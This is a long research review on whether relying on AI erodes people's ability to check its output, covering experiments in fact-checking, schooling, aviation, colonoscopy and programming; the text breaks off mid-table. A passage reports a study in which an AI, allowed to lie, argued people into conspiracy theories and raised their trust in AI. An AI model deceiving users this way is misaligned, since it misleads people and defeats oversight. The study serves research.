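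However, the experiment tested explanations under somewhat unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. An AI instructed to find errors would have defended fewer wrong answers. Still, a user who asks a chatbot "why is this right?" gives it much the same instruction.

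People with the whole article did better than people with the explanation on longer answers, such as lists and summaries. On short answers, such as where a study took place, the kind of help made no reliable difference. A reader can often check a place name against a single sentence, but a single sentence can't show what a summary left out.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such harm from AI explanations when the evidence was one click away on the same page. They showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims and asked whether they would use each verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. People accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation and 39% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

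Nearly two thirds of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Pew's browsing records, people hardly ever clicked on the sources in AI summaries. Unlike most people using Google, the participants were there to judge claims, but the gap is so large that convenience may also explain some of it. They didn't have to leave the page or find the relevant part of a long document.

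The explanations replaced some reading. Of the people who had no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with a little over half of those who had one. The people with explanations made decisions that were no worse, so they seem to have skipped evidence they didn't need. The experiment lasted half an hour, so it doesn't show whether people who skip evidence for months would still read it well when they had to.

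### A corrected belief and a better reader

The best evidence that talking with an AI can improve what people believe comes from a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, and had a chatbot answer their reasons politely and with evidence. According to Rani and colleagues' summary, belief in the theory fell by 22%, and the fall lasted. A printed rebuttal can't respond to each reader in this way, because its author has to guess which reasons the reader finds convincing.

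The effect seems to have depended on the evidence, because in follow-up work it disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without giving any facts against the theory. So people changed their minds when they heard a good argument, and weren't just deferring to a machine or enjoying the attention. Mercier and Sperber predict much the same for arguments that come from someone else.

But they may respond much the same way to a bad argument that resembles a good one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI talk with 3,996 Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It shifted people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Those it had argued into the theory found the AI more informative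 than those it had argued out of the theory did, and they also came away trusting AI more.

Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes of mind than arguing for it, and people who had been misled believed the theory less after they were corrected. Even so, many of them couldn't tell from the conversation that the AI was misleading them, and an overseer has to be able to tell.

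Correcting someone's belief does not by itself make them a better reader. Suppose a man thinks the Moon landings were staged because the flag seems to wave. A chatbot explains that a rod held the flag out and that it swung when the astronauts moved it, and he gives up the theory. He is better off for as long as he remembers the explanation. Next month he reads that a vaccine must be dangerous because somebody fell ill after having it. To see what is wrong with that argument, he has to ask how many people fall ill in an ordinary week, which he did not learn to do from the explanation about the flag.

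Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether people kept the corrected belief, while Rani and colleagues tested whether people could judge new items. Their results are compatible. Dialogue can correct particular mistakes, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes people better at finding mistakes by themselves.

The difference is smaller when the next text is on the same subject. Knowledge helps people evaluate what they read, so someone whose chatbot has explained how clinical trials work will probably find more flaws in a bad trial. A hospital pharmacist who checks AI-written advice about the same forty drugs every week could gain a good deal from having her mistakes corrected, while an official who reads about vaccines one day and bus lanes the next would gain less.

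### Interfaces that make people check

If conversation makes readers less wary, designers could build checking into the conversation. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) tested this with 477 people and an AI assistant that spread misinformation. The study varied how conversational the assistant was and whether people had no way to verify its claims, a visible reminder, an optional check or a compulsory one.

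People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to its manner, which they say kept people from thinking of it as a machine with a machine's limitations. People who did a check found the misinformation less credible.

That was the right response to this assistant. But an experiment in which the assistant gives only false answers can't show whether checking makes people more discerning or just more suspicious of everything. To find out, researchers would need the assistant to give accurate answers as well.

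Reminders take less effort than compulsory checks, but they may not work. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that cues to verify an AI search result did not make people more likely to verify it. A label such as "verify this answer" might even reassure people by suggesting that the answer would pass a check. People checked when they already doubted the content, and checked less when the sources looked credible. This is a problem for overseers because convincing errors don't raise doubt.

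A compulsory check doesn't depend on the user doubting the answer, but it takes time on every answer, including the many that are fine. It may also become a formality, because a user can open the required source and click "continue" without reading a line, as people do with terms and conditions.

As Trattner notes, Liao and Sundar measured what people thought of the assistant at the time, not how they judged new claims later. Compulsory checking could build a habit, or at least give people some of the practice they lose when they are given a finished answer. Equally, people could check only when required to, like drivers who buckle up when a seat-belt alarm sounds but forget in a car without one.

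## Lasting loss of skill, and what only looks like it

Premise 4 also claims that the weakness lasts. Most experiments on AI use, including Liu and colleagues' work with fractions, test people within minutes of taking the AI away, so they can't show whether it lasts. Losing a skill is only one of several reasons people can do badly without an AI, though writers on AI often call any poor result "erosion" or "atrophy".

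Suppose an auditor has used an AI to read company accounts for a year, and accounts that used to take her an hour now take ten minutes. She is making less effort, which is what the AI is for. Her manager then switches the AI off for a day and gives her accounts with ten errors in them, and she finds only four. She may just be out of practice, and would find eight by the end of the week. If the firm already used the AI when she joined, she may never have learned to find the other six. She may have been able to find eight a year ago and have lost the skill since. Or she may still be able to find eight but see no point in doing by hand what the AI will do again tomorrow.

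The manager should respond differently in each case. An auditor who is out of the habit needs a few days' notice, one who never learned needs teaching, one who has lost the skill needs practice, and one who sees no point needs a reason to try.

| What happened | What a study would have to do to show it |
|---|---|
| Less effort in the moment | Record how long people work and what they open while they have the AI |
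| A dip just after the AI goes | Test people without the AI at once and again weeks later, and find that the gap closes |
| A skill never learned | Assign beginners at random to learn with or without AI, then test everyone unaided weeks later |
| A skill lost | Measure people who already have the skill, assign half at random to use AI for months, then test everyone unaided, more than once |
| Less willingness to try | Pay some people for correct answers, and find that the gap closes for them |

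Taking a test is itself practice, so people who are tested repeatedly might recover because of the tests and not the passage of time. Researchers can avoid this by testing different people at different delays.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that lost skill is the easiest kind of harm to detect, because earlier assessments show that the person could once do the task. In principle it is also the simplest to treat, by restoring the practice that the AI displaced. But detecting the loss depends on having those earlier assessments. A hospital may have them for its trainees, but hardly any government department has a record of how well its officials read reports in 2021.

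### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers who want to know what an AI does to people's checking skills can easily measure the wrong thing. Trattner proposes two quantities to keep the questions apart. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is about what people can do later:

ETE = later unaided accuracy on new claims after one kind of practice − the same accuracy after another kind of practice

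The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is about what the AI adds now, for people who have all had the same practice:

TRC = accuracy now with the AI − accuracy now without it

The later test comes a week or two after the practice. "Unaided" means without that AI or anything equivalent, but researchers may allow ordinary web search if they say so.

Suppose a newspaper trains 200 new fact-checkers. Half of them, chosen at random, practise for a month with a chatbot that gives a verdict on each claim, and the rest practise without it. At the end of the month, the chatbot group judges 90% of claims correctly with the chatbot and 65% without it, so the TRC is 25 points. Two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without the chatbot. The chatbot group gets 66% right and the other group gets 74%, so the ETE is minus 8 points.

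An editor who saw both figures might have trainees learn without the chatbot and use it once they are trained. She would give everyone the chatbot if she saw only the first figure, and ban it if she saw only the second.

Trattner warns that Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) measures neither dependence nor lost skill, although its name suggests that a high figure means people have become dependent. If a better version of the chatbot raised the fact-checkers' accuracy with it to 95%, the TRC would rise to 30 points even though the fact-checkers themselves hadn't changed.

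A negative ETE doesn't show lost skill either. If the trainees could correctly judge 60% of equally difficult claims before the course, both groups improved, but the chatbot group improved less. In beginners, then, a negative ETE is evidence of skills they didn't learn. To find out whether someone has lost a skill, researchers need an earlier score on a test of the same difficulty.

Trattner's study of 552 American adults illustrates the problems. Participants practised judging ten health claims. One group saw an AI's answer first, a second saw evidence and judged each claim before the AI answered, and a third practised with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 people came back and judged sixteen new claims using evidence cards but no AI answer.

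In this study, people who had to think before seeing the answer did no better than people who saw it first, although many designers would expect them to learn more. The odds of being right were about 21% lower for those who had to think first, but that difference could just about be chance.

The study also tried to measure how much the AI helped, but people in the two AI groups always judged four claims with it before judging four without it. Without the AI, accuracy fell by about 19 points in the answer-first group and 28 in the evidence-first group. Trattner points out that tiredness could explain some of the drop. The AI was always right, so even this unusually relevant study didn't test whether people could catch its mistakes.

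### Answers, hints and a surprise test

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment in which an AI improved people's performance during practice but harmed their later results. About 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. Some practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI.

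*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that pupils who had ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than the controls in practice but 17% worse in the exam. The version with hints largely avoided this harm.

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most pupils with ordinary GPT-4 just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. Some may therefore have done badly because they copied faulty working, not only because they skipped the practice. A current model would rarely get school mathematics wrong, which removes one cause of the harm but also gives pupils less reason to work anything out themselves.

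It seems more likely that the pupils who asked for answers scored lower because they hadn't learned the material than because losing the chatbot briefly threw them off. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) point out in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that the exam took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice. On timing alone, the fall in scores could be a brief dip. But the pupils with the hint-giving tutor lost their AI at the same moment and did about as well as the controls. If losing a chatbot were enough to lower scores, they should have done badly too.

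The comparison also fills a gap in Liu and colleagues' results, because the researchers here decided who got hints. In Liu and colleagues' study, people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers, but participants chose which to ask for.

A much smaller trial tested students after a much longer delay. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a short presentation about AI, randomly assigning them to use either ChatGPT or books, databases and ordinary web search. About 45 days later, Barcaui gave them a surprise test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right, compared with 68.5% for the others.

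A gap of 11 points after six weeks is large enough to matter in teaching, and a temporary dip can't explain it. But only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the control group had avoided AI. Barcaui also says that each student was assigned one topic and that the test covered all the topics, but elsewhere says that every student studied all of them. This makes it hard to tell how many of the questions were on topics a given student had worked on.

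Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, and illustrates this with a steeper forgetting curve. Both groups' curves start at 100%, but this is an assumption, because no one tested the students right after they had studied. The results would also fit if the ChatGPT group knew less from the first day and forgot at the same rate as the other group. That would be another case of people not learning something in the first place.

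The ChatGPT group also spent less time studying, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5. The remaining gap may mean that students learn less per hour with ChatGPT than without it, but the adjustment is rough because it relies on students' own reports of how long they studied.

### Thirty months in Chinese schools

Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China for 30 months, a much longer period than Barcaui studied, while the pupils used AI as they pleased. The data came from monthly closed-book exams, entrance exams and homework that pupils collected and handed in online. Hardly any of the pupils used generative AI in September 2022, and about 80% did by June 2025.

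About six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower.

Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so the result depends on a method that uses their different starting dates. For a pupil who started in March 2024, the researchers take the change in her scores since February and subtract the change over the same months among similar pupils who never started. This gives the effect of AI only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without it.

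We have good evidence for that assumption up to the month when each pupil started using AI, because the two groups had almost identical scores until then, but nobody can check it afterwards. For example, a girl who loses interest in school in March may start using AI that month for that reason, and her grades would have fallen anyway.

The World Bank blog post *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, by Gabriel Demombynes, gives the example of children whose parents move away to find work. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI ever had a fall as large as the average AI user's. Pupils in trouble might take up AI and so no longer count as non-users, but such falls were also very rare in 2022 and 2023, when few pupils used AI. Family troubles could therefore explain some of the effect, but hardly most of it.

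The dates of first AI use are a weaker point, because pupils reported them in June 2025, sometimes more than two years later. Teachers told them to check when they had registered their accounts, but the researchers don't know how many did. If pupils had often given dates that were too late, their scores should have started falling before the reported month, but they didn't.

The effect is surprisingly large, at 1.4 standard deviations. By comparison, a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria, cited by Demombynes, found a gain of 0.31. Part of the difference comes from how Strömberg and colleagues measured the effect. They averaged seven to nine subjects, which evens out a pupil's good and bad results and so narrows the spread between pupils. Measured against the spread in a single subject, the effect is about half as large. That is still very large for an ordinary classroom, which is a good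 reason to repeat the analysis in another county.

Pupils who let the AI do their homework seem to account for most of the harm. About 81% of AI users finished faster than the quickest non-users and scored about as well on the homework as the AI would have. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had only small losses.

This last result is encouraging, but some people have overstated it. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay by a critic of AI in schools, quotes an email in which Strömberg says that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on their homework, each of them in a single month. So there is almost no data on very diligent AI users. Pupils who kept working may also have been more conscientious in ways that earlier exam scores don't capture.

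The entrance exams for high school and college come closest to testing whether the harm lasts. Pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high-school exam and 18% lower on the college exam. Across all AI users, including recent ones, scores were about 7% lower. Few pupils had started by mid-2023, so the larger figures come from a small group. Pupils also take these exams only once or twice, and the researchers couldn't check whether the groups' scores had followed parallel trends beforehand.

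Strömberg and colleagues say the fall was slow because entrance exams cover several years of work. A pupil who started using AI in January 2025 would not have learned what her teachers taught that spring, but she would still know what she had learned before. If that is right, it counts against deskilling, because a pupil who was losing existing skills should soon do worse on the old material too. The largest study of lasting harm therefore mainly shows pupils failing to learn new things.

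Schools or pupils may also be adapting. In early 2023, five months of AI use was associated with a fall of about 25% in monthly exam scores. By June 2025, the fall associated with the same length of use was about 16%.

### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian and colleagues carried out the ten-year analysis of tutoring software that *PAUSE* cites, using American students' records from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that students have to solve by moving things around on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% for college students, 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students. It barely fell for ten-year-olds.

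In a separate placement test for college mathematics, students also got faster at word problems, but only when nobody was supervising them. This suggests that they were using AI rather than becoming quicker at mathematics.

The researchers measured what students had retained using 6,698 answers to supervised questions that the software had chosen at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 60% of word problems right, that would mean a fall to about 53%. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

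The students are different each year, and the data don't record who used AI. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that a change in the students can't explain the result, because scores on word problems rose in unsupervised tests. But that rise only shows that students get help when they can. Students could also have become worse readers, as the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds suggest, and weak readers would have more trouble with word problems than with graphs. AI use and weaker reading may each explain part of the fall.

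### Experiments that found no harm

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got nearly the opposite result to Barcaui. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. About a week later, everyone took a test and wrote another essay without any help.

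The students who had been allowed AI scored about 5 percentage points higher on the later test than the others, who averaged 49.5%. Their unaided essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question. In the first session, they had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

Study time probably explains much of the difference between this experiment and Barcaui's. At Middlebury both groups studied for about the same time, in a room with proctors and little else to do. In Brazil students could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. So AI may help people learn more per hour but also lead them to study for fewer hours. Contractor and Reyes also make this point, and they don't claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

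They also read the students' chats. About half of the students who used AI asked it mainly for explanations, while about a third had it do the work. Those who had it do the work wrote much better first essays than students without AI, but a week later the advantage had vanished. Those who asked for explanations kept more of their gains, although the estimate of this difference is imprecise and the students chose for themselves how to use AI.

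Other experiments have also found gains. When Contractor and Reyes put their estimates beside 22 others from 13 randomised experiments, the average effect of AI on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The gains often came from AI that coached people, and the losses from AI that could do the practice for them. But only two of the other experiments tested how well people retained what they learned, one after a day and one after a week, and both found gains.

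Sheer Karny and colleagues reported in 2024 on a task in which people made a series of decisions as conditions changed. According to Trattner's summary, people did better while they had AI help, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit afterwards. There may still have been a loss, because a small experiment can easily miss one.

A trial at Komazawa University in Tokyo, *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, shows how much the task can matter. In its first experiment, 50 students learned to write an essay with or without Google's chatbot, and all wrote unaided two weeks later. Those who had used the chatbot averaged 6.50 and the others 6.23. With so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point gain to a 1.1-point loss from using the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit or a fairly serious harm.

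The second experiment, with 65 students, was about writing references. Two weeks later, the students who had used the chatbot scored 5.98, compared with 7.54 for those who hadn't, a gap of 1.3 standard deviations that is much too large to be chance. The researchers suggest that the strict rules for references made the task more burdensome, so students were more tempted to leave it to the chatbot. Essays have few such rules. Overseers also have tedious rules to master, and this trial suggests that people may be especially likely to skip learning them, although writing a reference is a different skill from judging a source.

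### What surveys can't show

Many articles about AI and thinking cite two surveys from 2025. In one, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked knowledge workers about their use of generative AI at work, and many said that it reduced the effort they put into critical thinking. In the other, Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI more also did more cognitive offloading and scored lower on critical thinking, according to the summary in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026).

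Lee and colleagues' survey is about how much effort people make while using AI. An editor who thinks less hard about a press release when a chatbot drafts it may still edit as well as before without the chatbot. People are also poor judges of what AI does for them. At Middlebury, students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by about 25 percentage points, roughly five times the real effect.

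Gerlich measured people only once, so his survey can't show that anyone's thinking has changed. Using AI a lot might make people worse at critical thinking, or people who dislike critical thinking might use AI a lot. Shaw and Nave's experiments give some reason to suspect the second explanation, since people who enjoyed hard thinking less were more likely to accept whatever the chatbot told them. Age or schooling could also affect both AI use and critical thinking.

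Surveying the same people several times would help establish the order of events, but it would still record their opinions rather than test their skills. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and describes "skill erosion", but its evidence includes how confident they felt about solving problems and checking the AI's answers. A person's confidence may fall because they have lost a skill or because they have learned how hard the problems always were.

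The research as a whole relies heavily on self-reports. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 584 empirical papers for *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. Only 21 were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. They searched only for negative effects, so their collection can't show how often researchers find none.

The history of the "Google effect" is a reason to be careful. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published experiments suggesting that people who expect to be able to look something up remember where to find it rather than the information itself. The idea spread quickly, but in 2018 a team led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated one of the paper's experiments, along with 20 other social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and did not reproduce its result.

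The experiment that failed tested whether difficult trivia questions make people think of computers, by timing how long they took to name the colour of computer-related words. It did not test memory, so the claim about memory may still be right, but the evidence for the whole account was weaker than its fame suggested. Eight years later, Žnidarič and colleagues still call the effect "well-documented". Kosmyna and colleagues' brain recordings have also become famous, and nobody has yet repeated them.

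Žnidarič and colleagues mention other scares that looked weaker after further study. For example, researchers once reported that having a phone nearby, even unused, reduces people's mental capacity, but in a recent meta-analysis the effect was often indistinguishable from zero. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, which, unlike an unused phone, can do people's homework for them.

### The main studies side by side

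Researchers know much less about how AI affects people who already have a skill than about how it affects students. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the field evidence that people who use AI become less capable without it consists of one contested study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

The ideal study for human oversight would take people already good at checking AI work, have half of them rely on AI for a year, and then test how many faults each group can find alone. None of the studies in the table does this. Those with long delays tested schoolwork or general knowledge, and Irons and colleagues, who had people check an AI's answers against articles, didn't test them again later. There is fairly good evidence that learners who hand their practice over to AI learn less, but very little that competent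 overseers lose skills they already have.

| Study | Randomised? | Tested after a delay? | Compared with | Tested an oversight task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No, within minutes | Working without AI | No, fractions and reading |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No, straight afterwards | No help, or dearer help | No, logic puzzles |
| Shaw and Nave | Yes | No | Working without AI | Partly, the AI was sometimes wrong |
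| Irons and colleagues | Yes | No | Reading the article or extracts | Yes, checking an AI's answers |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Yes | Three days | Taking notes | No, history passages |
| Rani and colleagues | No group without AI | Two weeks between sessions | The same people earlier | Partly, real and fabricated news |
| Trattner | Yes | About eight days | Another way of presenting the AI | Partly, health claims with an AI that was always right |
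| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | No, same session | Practising without AI | No, mathematics |
| Barcaui | Yes | About 45 days | Studying without AI | No, knowledge of AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | About a week | Studying without AI for as long | No, knowledge and essays |
| *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* | Yes | Two weeks | Learning without AI | No, essays and references |
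| Strömberg and colleagues | No | Months to two years | Pupils who never used AI | No, school exams |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | No | Yes, but the delay varied | Problems harder to paste into a chatbot | No, mathematics |
| Gerlich | No | No | People who used AI less | No, critical-thinking measures |
| Lee and colleagues | No | No | Workers' own impressions | No, reported effort |

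## What happens to people who supervise automated systems at work

Researchers were studying what automation does to pilots and plant operators decades before chatbots existed, because a pilot who flies badly without an autopilot may kill people, a more serious result than a pupil's poor mark for work done without a chatbot. People in such jobs have already learned their skills, so they are the best group in which to study skill loss.

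Most of the machines that people supervise at work don't converse. An autopilot holds a course, and the software that some doctors use in bowel examinations marks suspicious growths on a screen. Programmers are the exception, because they question and instruct their AI assistants in ordinary language. Evidence about pilots and doctors applies to people who check an AI's written work only where the mental demands are similar.

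### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge begins with an engineer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the engineer couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation leaves people badly prepared for both.

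Taking over from an automated system requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may be a novice again. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual.

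To find a fault, an operator needs to know how the plant behaves. People build this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that operators had gained by running them manually, which later operators would never have had the chance to do. In today's terms, the older operators risked deskilling, or losing skills they already had, and the younger ones risked never-skilling, or not gaining those skills.

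The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act before she has had time to do this.

Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a machine for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

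Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in how a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Because operators get so little practice with reliable systems, the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

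Much of this applies to someone checking an AI-written report, who also learns to recognize faults by finding them. But in many of Bainbridge's hardest cases, the operator has only seconds or minutes to respond, while an official checking a report may have days. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how fast skills fade. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

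### What pilots kept and what they lost

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how prolonged use of automation had affected pilots' ability to fly manually. Sixteen experienced pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator as the automation was removed in stages. Inside Science describes what each stage required. With the autopilot off, the pilots flew by hand but followed directions from the computer's flight director. When that was off too, they had to work out the directions from the instruments. With all the automation off, they had to keep track in their heads of where they were, where they were going and where they should have been.

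The pilots were still good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. According to *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), they had become worse at some of the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of that position was "flat-out intellectual work". Research in the 1970s had found much the same pattern among pilots who took breaks from flying.

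So Bainbridge seems to have been more right about knowledge and awareness than about skill at the controls. That is bad news for the oversight of AI, because checking a report is almost entirely the kind of work that the pilots had become worse at.

The comparison is loose. Keeping track of an aircraft's position is somewhat like sustained reasoning because each step depends on the last, but it has little in common with tracing a source. The study also included only 16 pilots and had no record of how well they had navigated before they used so much automation.

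The pilots' attention may have mattered as well as their practice. AINonline (2014) reports that pilots who relied more on computers and let their minds wander were more likely to have rusty cognitive skills. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots follow the flight while the automation is on. But pilots whose minds wander may have been weaker navigators to begin with.

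### Doctors before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence that experts lose skill by working with AI comes from four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It ran on some days and switched off automatically on others.

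In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

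Doctors who had been finding adenomas in about 28 of every 100 patients were now finding them in about 22. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to 10.5. Some reports call it a 6% fall, which makes it sound much smaller than it is, because the doctors were finding adenomas in roughly a fifth fewer patients.

Each of these 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

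But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for bowel cancer. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

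Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall in detection remained. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which would tend to raise the detection rate. But the study could not fully adjust for why patients were being examined, because the clinics had not recorded the reason for 37% of them. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

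Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This is puzzling because randomised trials suggest that such software raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have become so much worse at finding adenomas that the software only partly made up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without the software even if the doctors had lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefits because using it had made doctors worse on the days they worked without it. Data from similar clinics that never installed the software would have helped show which explanation is right.

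Even if the software did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors did nearly half of the later examinations without it, so they were still practising. They may have searched less thoroughly because they had got used to help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while such software was running. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed instead.

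In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. Their Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

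| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before the software | With it | Without it, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (software still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (software removed) |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (software removed) |

Neither Norwegian group performed detectably worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been a temporary effect that disappears some time after doctors stop using the software.

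This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden some harm. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

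Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not fall after the software was introduced. An editorial about that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal", although three years of extra experience could again have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

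Together, these studies suggest that experts may perform worse without AI during periods of regular use, but the studies provide little evidence that the loss lasts. Even a temporary loss would matter for oversight, because most people who oversee AI also use it.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

The evidence about programmers is closer to everyday use of chatbots. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

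The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Shen and Tamkin describe it as a 17% reduction. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin designed the quiz with oversight in mind. They tested whether people understood the concepts and could read and debug code. They left out writing code because an AI or a web search can easily correct the syntax. Debugging, which means finding errors and working out why they occur, is the skill people need most when they check AI-written code. The largest gap was in debugging, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026).

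Shen and Tamkin think the programmers who worked without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. This fits Bainbridge's view that operators learn how a plant behaves by acting and seeing the results.

They also watched recordings of everyone's screens and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
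|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
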